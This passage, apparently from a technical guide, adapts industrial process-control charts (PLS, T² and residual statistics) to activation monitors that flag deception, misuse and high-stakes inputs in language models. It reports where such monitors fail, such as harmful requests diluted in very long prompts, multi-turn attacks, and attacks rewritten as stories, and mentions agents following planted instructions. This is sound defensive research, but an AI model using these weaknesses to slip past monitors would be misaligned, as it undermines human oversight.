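The gap between the F-based and chi-squared limits grows when there are fewer examples per component. With 2 components and 30 examples, the F-based limit is 11.7. With 20 components and 200 examples, it is about 44, compared with a chi-squared limit of 37.6.

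These limits apply to new cases. To check the reference examples, the operator needs a limit based on the beta distribution. The software manual *Specialized Control Charts* gives this limit. For the same 200 examples and 2 components, it is about 9.0, which is lower than the limit for new cases because each reference example helped to determine the mean and covariance and so lies slightly closer to the centre.

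A simpler rule sets the limit at the mean of T² plus three standard deviations. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (Duma, Jorry and colleagues, 2025) uses this as a 99% limit. But T² has a long right tail, so the usual three-sigma reasoning does not apply. With 2 components and a known covariance, the rule gives a limit of 8, which 1.8% of normal cases would exceed, rather than the intended 1%.

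### Textbook limits for the residual

SPE has a more complicated distribution because the residual can vary more in some directions than in others. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the residual along its principal axes, and define θ₁ = Σλᵢ, θ₂ = Σλᵢ² and θ₃ = Σλᵢ³. If the residuals are normal with mean zero, SPE has mean θ₁ and variance 2θ₂.

The statistician George Box approximated its distribution by g times a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom, where

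g = θ₂/θ₁ and h = θ₁²/θ₂.

This approximation has the right mean and variance. An operator can also estimate g and h without computing the λᵢ. If the SPE values in the reference set have mean m and variance s², then g = s²/(2m) and h = 2m²/s².

The main alternative is a formula that Jackson and Mudholkar published in 1979, assuming a known covariance matrix. It sets the limit at

θ₁ [1 + θ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/θ₁² + z h₀√(2θ₂)/θ₁]^(1/h₀), with h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²),

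where z is the matching point of the standard normal distribution, 2.33 for a 1% rate. In the worked example with two components, only the third dimension is left in the residual, and its variance is 0.25. Box's method gives a limit of 1.66, which is exact in this case, and the Jackson–Mudholkar formula gives 1.65. The statistics package JMP uses the Jackson–Mudholkar limit for models based on principal components and the scaled chi-squared limit for PLS models. Yu and Sun also recommend the scaled chi-squared limit.

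Box's limit and the Jackson–Mudholkar limit can differ greatly when a few directions dominate the residual. Suppose 999 residual directions have a variance of 1 and another has a variance of 1,000. The true 1% limit is about 7,630. Box's method gives h ≈ 4, which treats the thousand directions as roughly four. Its limit is about 6,640, so 1.8% of normal cases would raise an alarm. The Jackson–Mudholkar limit is about 11,200, which 0.14% would exceed.

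Both formulas assume that the residuals are normal, as they are in this example. The residuals of real activations may not be, and the error could then be larger. The usual remedy is to take the limits from the observed quantiles of the two statistics, as *Real-time Monitoring of Functional Data* does.

### Three activations on the charts

The worked example had three dimensions, two equally common classes with means at (0.8, 0.4, 0) and (−0.8, −0.4, 0), and two PLS components. The table shows two versions of T² for three new activations, which are A = (4, 2, 0), B = (−4, 2, 0) and C = (0, 0, 2) when measured from the overall mean. One version uses the mean and covariance of both classes pooled, and the other uses those of the negative class alone. The T² limit assumes 200 reference examples.

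| Statistic | A | B | C | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour score | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| T², both classes pooled | 8 | 8 | 0 | 9.5 |
| T², negative class only | 16.9 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| SPE | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.66 |

The two components cover the first two dimensions, so the pooled T² is x₁²/4 + x₂²/1. For both A and B this gives 16/4 + 4/1 = 8. Yet A's behaviour score is well above that of a typical positive example, while B's first two entries cancel, so its score is zero. If the operator lowered the T² limit to 6.1, which corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate, both would raise the same alarm.

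T² also has no sign. The activation (−4, −2, 0) has a behaviour score of −1.6, far on the side of the negative examples, but its pooled T² is again 8. A T² alarm therefore doesn't show whether the labelled behaviour caused it.

For this reason the behaviour score needs its own chart, with only an upper limit. Among the negative examples, the score averages −0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.47. If the scores are normally distributed, the 1% limit is about 0.77. A easily exceeds this limit, but B does not.

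A separate chart also detects smaller changes in the behaviour. An activation that differs from the negative mean only along the behaviour direction crosses that chart's one-sided limit at 2.3 standard deviations. It crosses the T² limit only at 3.1 standard deviations with two components, or at about 4.8 with ten components and a known covariance. The T² limit rises with each added component to allow for that component's chance variation, which makes T² less sensitive to a change in a single direction.

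C is normal on every chart except the residual (SPE) chart, because its third entry is four standard deviations from the mean and neither component uses that entry. A user might produce a similar activation with a language or file format that was missing from the examples. The SPE alarm shows that the activation differs from the reference set in a way the labels don't cover. The difference could be harmless or a new form of misuse.

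Duma and colleagues write that the residual chart usually signals first when an industrial process goes out of control. They also show that both charts can fail to detect a fault. In the Tennessee Eastman process, a benchmark simulation of a chemical plant, linear charts barely detected a step change in the temperature of one feed, and adding principal components did not help.

### Which examples define normal?

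A's T² is far above the limit when the reference data come from the negative class alone, but below it when they come from both classes pooled together. The pooled covariance includes the gap between the two class means, so the chart treats a move from the negative class to the positive one as ordinary variation.

This effect has a simple formula when the classes are equally common and have the same covariance. Let R² be the share of label variance that the components explain. At the mean of the positive class,

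T² = R² with pooled moments, and
T² = 4R²/(1 − R²) with the moments of the negative class.

In the worked example, R² is 0.32 and the two values are 0.32 and 1.9. If the components separated the classes well enough to raise R² to 0.9, the two values would be 0.9 and 36. With pooled moments, T² at the centre of the positive class cannot exceed 1, however well the components separate the classes.

The mistake is easy to make because the standard industrial formulas compute Λ from the scores of every example in the PLS fit. This is reasonable in a factory. Pan and colleagues describe building these models from normal operating data, in which the label is a continuous measurement of product quality that varies even when nothing is wrong. But a deception monitor needs deceptive examples to find the components, because with negative examples alone, every label is the same and its covariance with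 the activations is zero.

The operator should therefore fit the components on both classes, then compute μ, Λ and the limits from negative examples only, preferably ones left out of the fit. If the residuals of the negative class don't average zero, the operator should subtract their mean before computing SPE.

The choice of negative examples also affects what the charts flag. If the examples are all short factual questions, an ordinary request for a short story may look abnormal on both charts. Adding fiction, code and long conversations widens the normal region and reduces these false alarms, but it can also make the charts miss cases of the behaviour that resemble the added material. A single mean and covariance may also describe the mixture badly if it forms separate clusters.

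### Component scores that have little to do with the label

Control engineers have long objected to using T² on PLS scores in this way. Because PLS favours high-variance directions, its components can contain a lot of variation that does not help to predict the label. Zhou, Li and Qin (2010), in *Total Projection to Latent Structures for Process Monitoring*, point out that standard PLS often needs many components for this reason. T² then gives alarms when the irrelevant variation changes. The preprint *Enhancing Multivariate Process Control Using Partial Least Squares* (2025) charts the predicted outputs instead, on the grounds that the usual T² chart leaves out the regression coefficients and signals too often. With a single label, this means charting the behaviour score.

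In the worked example, we can calculate exactly how much of each T² comes from the behaviour direction. With pooled moments, the behaviour score has a variance of 0.32. For A, the behaviour direction contributes 1.6²/0.32 = 8, which is all of its T². For B it contributes 0, so the whole T² of 8 comes from variation unrelated to the label.

There are several ways to make this separation part of the model:

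- *Orthogonal PLS* separates the variation in the activations that is uncorrelated with the label from the part that predicts it. With one label, it produces one predictive component and puts the rest of the variation it finds into orthogonal ones. Its predictions are the same as those of ordinary PLS with the same total number of components.
- *Total PLS*, which Zhou and colleagues introduced, divides the activation into four parts. It splits the component space into a part that predicts the label and a part that does not. It also splits the residual into high-variance directions, which get a T² chart, and the remainder, which gets an SPE chart.
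- *Concurrent PLS*, from Qin and Zheng (2013), in *Quality-Relevant and Process-Relevant Fault Monitoring with Concurrent Projection to Latent Structures*, uses five subspaces. Two of them concern variation in the measured output that the inputs don't predict. These are of no use in a deployed monitor, which has no true label to compare with its prediction. The other three correspond to the behaviour score, the main variation in the rest of the activation and a final residual.

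Splitting the residual also helps because PLS does not extract components in order of variance, so large amounts of ordinary variation can remain in the residual and hide small but unusual changes. In the earlier example of 999 directions with a variance of 1 and one with a variance of 1,000, a shift of 30 standard deviations along one of the small directions adds only 900 to SPE. With a limit of 6,640, it would raise an alarm about 3% of the time. If the large direction had its own chart, the limit for the remaining 999 would be about 1,106, and the same shift would nearly always raise an alarm.

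The measured benefits of total and concurrent PLS are modest. Zhang and colleagues compared PLS monitoring methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, with 31 process variables, 6 PLS components and a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. Six of the simulated faults did not affect the two quality indicators, so alarms during these faults counted as false. During one of the six, nearly every method raised alarms most of the time. For the other five, the average alarm rate was 8.2% for the ordinary PLS T² and 6.9% for the T² that total and concurrent PLS compute from the predicted indicators.

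The narrower statistic also missed more of the faults that affected the quality indicators. The share of samples that raised an alarm fell from 48.5% to 25.1% for one such fault and from 77.4% to 65.5% for another. The final residual chart in total PLS recovered these detections, but its alarm rate averaged 11.3% for the five harmless faults. *Quality-related fault detection approach based on orthogonal signal correction and modified pls* also cites later studies in which total PLS and similar modifications failed to reduce false alarms from faults unrelated to quality.

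A simple version seems sensible for an activation monitor. The behaviour score already contains all the label information that the fitted PLS model uses, so the operator can make it the main alarm and use T² and SPE to flag unusual activations for review. The operator could also remove the behaviour direction from T². B's remaining T² relative to the negative class would then be 8.0, above the one-dimensional limit of about 6.8, so B would raise an alarm unrelated to the behaviour score. The more elaborate methods are worth trying if ordinary variation dominates the residual, but nobody appears to have shown that they help on a language model.

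Yu and Sun instead describe a combined index that divides T² and SPE by their respective limits and adds the results. This reduces the number of charts, but the operator must then check the two terms separately to find out what kind of departure caused an alarm. The kind of departure matters because departures in industrial plants are often harmless. Li, Alcala and colleagues note in *Generalized reconstruction based contributions* that many alarms based on principal components are not followed by worse product quality, because control systems and recycling loops compensate for the disturbance.

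### Tracing an alarm to its source

When a chart signals in a factory, engineers can use a *contribution plot* to look for the sensor responsible. The plot shows each variable's share of the charted statistic as a bar. For SPE, the contribution of variable j is its squared residual, eⱼ², so the bars add up to the whole statistic. T² is harder to divide because its variables are correlated. Bersimis and colleagues note that there is more than one way to split it into independent parts.

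Pan and colleagues compare two methods that work for any statistic of the form xᵀMx, where M is a fixed matrix. *Complete decomposition* takes the squared entries of M^(1/2)x, which add up to the statistic. The *reconstruction-based contribution* of variable i is

(Mx)ᵢ² / Mᵢᵢ,

which is how much the statistic would fall if the operator replaced that variable with the value that makes the statistic smallest.

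Both methods suffer from *smearing*, in which a fault in one variable raises the contributions of others. If a single sensor has a large enough fault, the reconstruction-based method always gives that sensor the highest contribution, possibly tied with another. Complete decomposition does not guarantee this. In a simulation with five input sensors, Pan and colleagues added a fault to one sensor, and only the charts for variation unrelated to the output detected it. On the T² chart for that variation, complete decomposition never identified the faulty sensor, while the reconstruction-based method identified it in 22% to 66% of the detected cases, depending on the size of the fault. Both methods did much better when the faulty sensor directly affected the output.

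Language models pose a more basic problem. A technician can check whether a particular thermometer or valve is faulty, but a single entry of an activation usually has no fixed meaning because the residual stream has no privileged basis. For example, C's SPE of 4 comes entirely from the third dimension. If we rotate the second and third axes by 45 degrees, the residual becomes (0, √2, √2) up to sign, and each of those two dimensions contributes 2. The activation and its SPE are unchanged, but the plot now shows contributions from two variables instead of one.

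Contributions from whole components avoid this dependence on the axes, provided the operator did not standardise the dimensions before fitting. With pooled moments, A's T² of 8 is 5.9 from the first component plus 2.1 from the second, and for B the two numbers are reversed. But when the negative class is the reference, the component scores are generally correlated, so T² no longer divides uniquely between the components. Bersimis and colleagues warn that principal components do not always have a physical interpretation, and PLS components have the same weakness.

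The text is probably a better place to start. If the monitor scores tokens separately, the operator can find the ones with the largest T² or SPE and read the passage around them. The operator can also look up the reference examples with the most similar component scores, or compare the residual with directions fitted to known properties such as language, topic or fiction. A large overlap with the fiction direction would suggest a harmless explanation for the alarm, but someone would still have to read the response to confirm it.

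## How should the labels, layer and tokens be chosen?

PLS picks up whatever distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones, whether or not it is related to the behaviour. If the deceptive examples are longer than the honest ones, the first component will partly measure length. The operator's choice of examples, layer and tokens can therefore matter more than the regression. Nearly all the evidence on these choices comes from other kinds of probe, so applying it to PLS is mostly inference.

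### What the label marks

A label can describe the input, an action the model is about to take, or an output it has completed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) labels an input as high-stakes if its context suggests that the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, as when someone asks a general chatbot for medical advice. A monitor for this property can run before the model writes anything. But an alarm doesn't mean that anyone has done something wrong, because a medical question is high-stakes even if the model answers it well.

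Gao's AgentDojo probe predicted whether an agent would carry out a planted instruction. To label actions, the operator has to run the agent and record what it does. The probe must use only activations from before the action, or it may just detect that the action has happened. Randomness in the agent's actions also limits how well any probe can predict them. If the agent follows an instruction in 6 out of 10 runs from the same state, identical activations come with both labels. PLS accepts numerical labels, so the operator could instead label that state 0.6, the share of runs in which the agent followed the instruction.

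*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) includes an OpenAI experiment that used labels on completed outputs. Tillman and Mossing had a version of GPT-4o answer each question in SimpleQA five times. SimpleQA is a set of factual questions chosen to be difficult for that model. A language model with the answer key marked each answer. They kept only the questions with five correct or five incorrect answers. This removes borderline cases, but it also gives every answer to a question the same label, so a probe could do well by recognising questions that the model can't answer, without using the answers. To test whether a probe detects false statements, an operator would also need questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

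### Who assigns the labels

Experts labelled the short cyberattack prompts for the Gemini probes, as well as the 2,610 passages that Tillman and Mossing used to test for harassment and violence. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their training examples and to give each one a score from 1 to 10 for how high the stakes were and another for its own confidence. They discarded examples with a stakes score between 4 and 7 or a confidence below 8.

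They used the same filter on six existing evaluation datasets, which cover medical notes, mental health posts, tool use and harmful requests. The filter removed ambiguous cases, so the evaluation doesn't show how the probe would perform on the ones that arise in deployment. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the evaluation data, so a probe could score well by reproducing the way GPT-4o labels high stakes. The researchers checked some labels by hand and found substantial agreement, sometimes more than between two human annotators, which makes the labels credible.

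For PLS, it matters whether the label errors are random or systematic. If a labeller flips each label at random with probability ε, the expected covariance between the activations and the label becomes

(1 − 2ε)c,

where c is the covariance with the correct labels. With 10% errors the vector is 20% shorter but points the same way, so the first component is noisier without being biased. A labeller who marks every mention of a hospital as high-stakes would instead turn the component towards medical topics. Errors also contaminate the reference set. Positive examples mislabelled as negative raise the control limits, which makes the charts less sensitive to the behaviour.

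### Shortcuts and matched negatives

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the behaviour. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found one in a popular pair of datasets. The harmful prompts in AdvBench all end with a full stop, while the harmless instructions in Alpaca usually don't. A classifier that checked only the punctuation would separate the two almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed the final punctuation from every prompt before extracting activations.

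The effect on PLS is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a final full stop adds a fixed vector g to the activation, and that it appears in a share p₊ of the positive examples and p₋ of the negative ones. The difference between the class means, which gives the first PLS direction, is then

b + (p₊ − p₋)g,

where b is the difference due to everything else. If every positive example and 10% of the negative ones end with a full stop, the direction contains 0.9g. If the two shares are equal, g drops out.

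Removing all full stops makes the shares equal, but including them equally often in both classes does too, and also allows PLS to correct for them. When a feature varies in the training data without predicting the label, later PLS components can adjust the weights to reduce its effect on the behaviour score. PLS cannot do this for a feature that never appears in training. An operator should probably vary length, language and format within each class where possible, and keep their distributions the same across classes.

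Topic is harder to match because it often overlaps with the behaviour. Kramár and colleagues used *hard negatives*, harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones, such as requests to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked or to review code for vulnerabilities. Without such examples, a probe for cyberattacks could succeed by detecting any discussion of security. For multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and become malicious over several turns, the hard negatives were conversations that seemed to develop in the same way but stayed harmless.

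McKenzie and colleagues found that careful filtering still left some shortcuts. When they first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes prompts, the results depended too much on certain words. They then had GPT-4o invent situations and write queries for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also used a *bag-of-words* classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, to find and remove examples dominated by words such as "minor" and "trivial". The finished probe still classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and the classification changed when they removed the word "emergency".

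### Which layer to read

Researchers usually fit a probe at many layers and keep the one that performs best on held-out examples. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Their cross-validation accuracy rose until about layer 30 and then fell slowly. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied whether the same model distinguishes test prompts from real use, and their best probes came from layers 23 and 24. In GPT-4o, Tillman and Mossing got the best results about 75% of the way through the model. The best layer varies too much for a fixed rule such as "use the middle layer", although the middle is a reasonable place to start.

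Trying many layers makes the best one look better than it is. With 100 positive and 100 negative validation examples, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 80 independent useless probes would have an AUROC of about 0.60 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real bias is usually smaller, but the operator still needs separate data for the final test. Nguyen and colleagues chose their layers on the same benchmark they used for their main AUROC scores, so those scores are probably slightly too high.

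With PLS, the operator should choose the layer and the number of components together, since a layer that looks poor with one component may do well with three. The best layer for the behaviour score may not be the best for detecting unfamiliar inputs with the residual chart. The published layer comparisons measure only how well a probe predicts the label, so they don't show which layer is best for the residual chart.

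### How to combine the tokens

*Pooling* combines the activations of a text's tokens, or their scores, into a single result. McKenzie and colleagues compared six methods.

| Pooling | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | Score of the final token |
| Mean | Average of all the token scores |
| Maximum | Highest token score |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens |
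| Softmax | Weighted average that favours tokens with high scores |
| Attention | Weighted average with separately fitted weights |

The attention probe fits two vectors, q and v. If a_s is the activation of token s, the score is

Σ α_s (v · a_s), with α_s = exp(q · a_s) / Σ_r exp(q · a_r).

The vector v scores each token for the behaviour and q determines how much that token counts, but either can fail. In one example, the word "jammer" had a high behaviour score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes.

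On the six evaluation datasets, the attention, softmax and mean probes performed best, with similar results. The last-token probe was consistently poor. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation, and only the three best methods use every token in the final score. The mean probe was also the strongest when there were few training examples. This is encouraging for PLS because averaging is the simplest pooling method to combine with it.

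Tillman and Mossing reached the opposite conclusion about the last token. In their experiments, using the last token's activation worked substantially better than scaling the activations to the same length and averaging them. The two studies differ in model, layer, data and scaling, so it isn't clear why they disagree. The behaviour being monitored could also matter, since Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token holds most of the information about whether a film review is positive. An operator should therefore compare pooling methods separately for each behaviour.

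There are also two ways to take a maximum over tokens. McKenzie and colleagues scored each token and took the highest score, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Tillman and Mossing took the maximum of each entry of the activation over all tokens, then fitted a probe to the resulting vector. This second method depends on the arbitrary axes of the residual stream, and it made their plain probes worse. Llorente-Saguer used the same kind of maximum and still obtained very high AUROCs for harmful intent, so it can work, but the argument for using it is weak.

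Pooling also changes the direction a probe finds. In four small instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared a harm direction fitted to these maximum-pooled activations with one fitted to the last token of the formatted prompt. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart at the same layer, but each still separated harmful from harmless prompts when applied to the other's activations, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. So a component that predicts harmful intent is not the model's only "harm direction", and an operator who changes the pooling needs to refit the components and reset the limits.

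If activations are averaged over tokens, the behaviour score of the mean activation equals the mean of the tokens' behaviour scores, because the PLS prediction is linear. This isn't true of T² or the residual statistic, which square their inputs. Averaging over more tokens also reduces ordinary variation. If tokens were independent, component scores averaged over 20 tokens would have 100 times the variance of scores averaged over 2,000. The real difference is smaller because neighbouring tokens are correlated. Even so, control limits based on long responses could cause many false alarms on short ones.

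### Performance and cost on unseen datasets

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes only on the synthetic examples, but the best probes achieved a mean AUROC above 0.91 on the evaluation datasets. They outperformed language-model monitors with about one billion parameters and performed similarly to several with 8 to 12 billion. The largest prompted monitors, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, did best overall. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. The researchers conclude that neither these probes nor most of the language models should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

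The difference in computation is much larger than the difference in accuracy. An attention probe needs an estimated total of about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for a separate model with 8 billion parameters. This million-fold saving holds only if Llama 3.3 70B is also the model answering the user.

A small number of labelled examples from the intended setting also helped. After training the probe on synthetic data, the researchers trained it further on examples from each evaluation dataset that had a development set. Just 32 examples improved performance, and with more the probe outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Training on the synthetic and real examples together worked slightly less well than training on them in sequence. PLS has no direct equivalent of continued training, but an operator could refit it with extra weight on the real examples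 and test it on other examples from the same setting.

### When inputs become longer or change form

The Gemini study shows that a probe can work well on short prompts but fail when a harmful request is only a small part of the input. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes mostly on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or between whole code repositories. Similar harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

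The table gives error rates for four probes and a prompted Gemini model. All four probes use thresholds set on a separate validation set of short prompts.

| Monitor | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts | False alarms on multi-turn hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
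| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The mean probe fails because a 90-token request makes up 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so even very high scores on those tokens barely change the average. The ordinary attention probe can give harmful tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of other tokens still share the total weight.

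Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless 1,000-token prompt then raises a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. In the Gemini tests, one version of a maximum-based probe missed none of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 44% of the long harmless prompts.

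The *rolling attention* probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as its score. It kept both error rates low on long prompts, even though its training data included none. Adding long prompts to the training data of the ordinary attention probe worked about as well, but training then took 22 times as much compute.

No monitor did best on every test. The rolling attention probe missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues tested only inputs. Their error bars are often wide, so small differences between the probes mean little.

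These results suggest that a PLS monitor shouldn't average over an entire long prompt. The operator could instead average the activations over short windows, compute the three statistics for each window and use the highest value of each. The limits would then have to come from reference prompts as long as those in deployment, because a longer prompt has more windows that might exceed a limit. Some of the rolling attention probe's advantage may also come from the small neural network it first applies to each activation, which PLS lacks. A linear probe that used the maximum of a moving average missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 13.6% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of the multi-turn hard negatives.

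### Prompted probes and sparse autoencoders

Tillman and Mossing tested two ways of making the label easier to predict from activations. In one, *prompted probing*, the operator appends a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" to the text, runs the model on the result and fits a probe to the last token's activation. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at that token.

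The other method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had about 512,000 entries, with roughly 64 active for each token. They took each entry's maximum value over all tokens, then fitted a probe to the 1,000 entries whose averages differed most between the two classes.

Prompted probing and autoencoder probes were both compared with a plain linear probe on the last token, using the harassment, violence, SimpleQA and film-review data. Prompted probing was generally the best method when labels were scarce. With more labels, the autoencoder probes performed about as well on most tasks, and both methods tended to do better than the plain probe. Combining them improved results little. Asking the model for a yes-or-no answer also worked well, but with enough training data, all the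 probes were much better at detecting wrong answers on SimpleQA.

At the same performance on familiar text, the autoencoder probes did worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar text in two of four comparisons, while prompted probes matched or beat it in all four. The plain probe needs the least compute, because prompted probing requires another pass through the model and the researchers trained their autoencoder on more than 140 billion tokens. They did not test fine-tuned monitors directly, but they mention that a much smaller fine-tuned model matched or slightly exceeded their best results on harassment and violence.

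An operator could fit PLS to activations from prompted probing or from an autoencoder. With prompted probing, every reference example would have to go through the same prompt. An autoencoder might make contribution plots more useful, because its dictionary entries often have recognisable meanings. But most entries are zero for any given token, so the textbook limits for T² and the residual, which assume normal distributions, would be especially doubtful.

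### Checking for shortcuts

Comparing a probe with simple baselines can quickly reveal a shortcut. Nguyen and colleagues fitted their main probe to pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same question about whether the model was being tested, but one ended with the answer "(A)" and the other with "(B)". On a separate benchmark of test and deployment prompts, the probe's AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction from the same layer, 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for the number of special characters.

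The probe therefore detected more than length or special characters. It may still have used formatting, since the researchers noticed that the prompts it classified as tests often had more structure, and that it could classify ordinary mathematics questions as tests. A stronger check would compare the probe with one classifier that uses length, punctuation, language, topic and source together. For PLS, the random-direction baseline should use as many directions as PLS has components and fit their coefficients to the same labels, because several random directions together can predict better than one.

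A *text-only comparator* is a classifier that receives the same examples and labels as the probe but reads only the text. If a simple comparator, such as a bag-of-words model, matches the probe, the probe may be relying on vocabulary. If a more capable one, such as a fine-tuned language model, matches it, the behaviour may be visible in the text, and the main reason to use activations is that a probe needs less compute. McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with language models fine-tuned on the same synthetic data. The probes beat the fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B and the one-billion-parameter models, but a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B tended to do better than the probes.

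Another check is to hold out whole families of examples, such as one dataset, attack method or topic, instead of splitting at random. Random splits put the same shortcuts in the training and test data, so the test can't reveal them. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, and included three other datasets in the evaluation. One of these, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Across 12 small models, the difference-of-means direction had an average AUROC of 0.975 and detected 71% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

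This result applies directly to a one-component PLS model without standardisation, because it uses the same direction. A direction optimised for ranking was on average only about 9 degrees from this one but detected 80% of harmful prompts, so a second or third PLS component might also help. The first principal component of the harmless prompts had an AUROC of 0.665 and detected less than 5% of harmful prompts in every model. All the prompts were short, clean and in English, and the models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, so a deployed system might not perform as well.

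The operator should also choose the number of PLS components by cross-validation that leaves out one family at a time. With random splits, a component that captures a shortcut will appear to improve the prediction. Leaving out a whole family would penalise that component if the shortcut doesn't carry over to that family.

### Controlling for output confidence

A probe can also rely on the model's confidence in its next token, which the operator can read from the output probabilities without a probe. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much a linear probe relies on this confidence when it predicts the model's loss on each token. The loss is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability.

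Carmichael measured the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, then measured it again after removing the part of each that could be predicted from the probability of the model's most likely token and the length of the activation vector. In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60.3% of the original correlation, with a range from 43.8% to 75.8%.

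Some of the remaining signal appears to be real. After the same controls, probes trained on shuffled labels had an average correlation of 0.014 in GPT-2, and random probes were also close to zero. In a question-answering test, a probe that flagged 20% of cases caught about one in eight confident errors that monitoring output confidence missed. But in some models, including Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation after controls was at most about 0.1, and replacing the linear probe with a small neural network barely improved it.

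The 60% figure shouldn't be applied directly to a deception or misuse monitor. Loss and confidence both come from the same output probabilities, so they are bound to be closely related, while deception may have much less to do with confidence. For any label, an operator can still use the method to check whether the behaviour score predicts the label after controlling for confidence, length and other known features.

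PLS can include these controls in the fit. The operator regresses the label on the known features and uses the residual as the new label. The operator can also do the same to each entry of the activations. This second step doesn't change the first PLS direction, because regressing the features out of the label already removes their contribution to its covariance with the activations. But it makes the component scores uncorrelated with the known features over the training examples. The deployed monitor must then apply the same correction to every new activation, using the coefficients from the training data.

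Such controls can also remove useful information. If harmful requests are longer than harmless ones in deployment, length helps distinguish them, and a monitor that ignores it may miss more harmful requests. An operator could keep length as a separate input and use the monitor with controls to measure how much the activations add beyond length.

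## How is a threshold set, and how many false alarms follow?

An operator usually starts with an acceptable false alarm rate, such as one per hundred harmless responses, and needs a control limit that meets it. The textbook limits for T² and the residual statistic meet that rate only if activations are normally distributed. Real activations are not, and the limits can be badly wrong as a result, so setting the limit from held-out examples is safer.

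### Why normal-distribution limits fail

Activations often have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution with the same variance. In small open models, the tails are often closer to those of a logistic distribution, although the shape varies between models and directions. A component score adds up thousands of entries, so its distribution tends to be closer to normal, but this isn't guaranteed.

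Suppose a T² chart has one component, and its scores follow a logistic distribution with a known mean and variance. The textbook limit for a 1% false-positive rate then gives 1.9%. The limit for 0.1% gives 0.51%, and the limit for 0.01% gives 0.17%, which is 17 times the target. The relative error is largest for the strict limits that a service with heavy traffic would want.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes *massive activations* in the Llama and Qwen models, a few entries that often exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. According to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), they occur at very few tokens, unlike *outlier features*, which are dimensions with large values at most tokens. Llama 2 7B has 10 outlier features and Llama 2 13B has 25, but none of these dimensions contain massive activations.

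Massive activations can make a residual chart sensitive to response length. Suppose one token in every response has a value of 1,000 in a certain dimension, and the other tokens have values near zero. The average for that dimension is 2 in a 500-token response and 20 in a 50-token response. If the reference set contains only 500-token responses and the PLS components don't use this dimension, it adds (20 − 2)² = 324 to the short response's residual statistic. If the other 4,095 dimensions each had a per-token variance of 1 and the tokens were independent, they would add about 82 in total.

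The operator can leave these tokens out of the average. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that massive activations stay largely the same whatever the input, so leaving them out probably loses little information about the behaviour.

Correlation between tokens causes a different problem by making a reference set look larger than it is. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the average dot product between centred and scaled activations at two positions in a text, using five language models and two collections of English text. The correlations extended over many tokens and generally grew with depth. Part of the correlation came from features that stayed active over consecutive tokens, and part from the average activation of each text, which all its tokens share.

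If each value has a correlation of ρ with the one before it and the correlation fades geometrically, N observations contain about as much information about the mean as

N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

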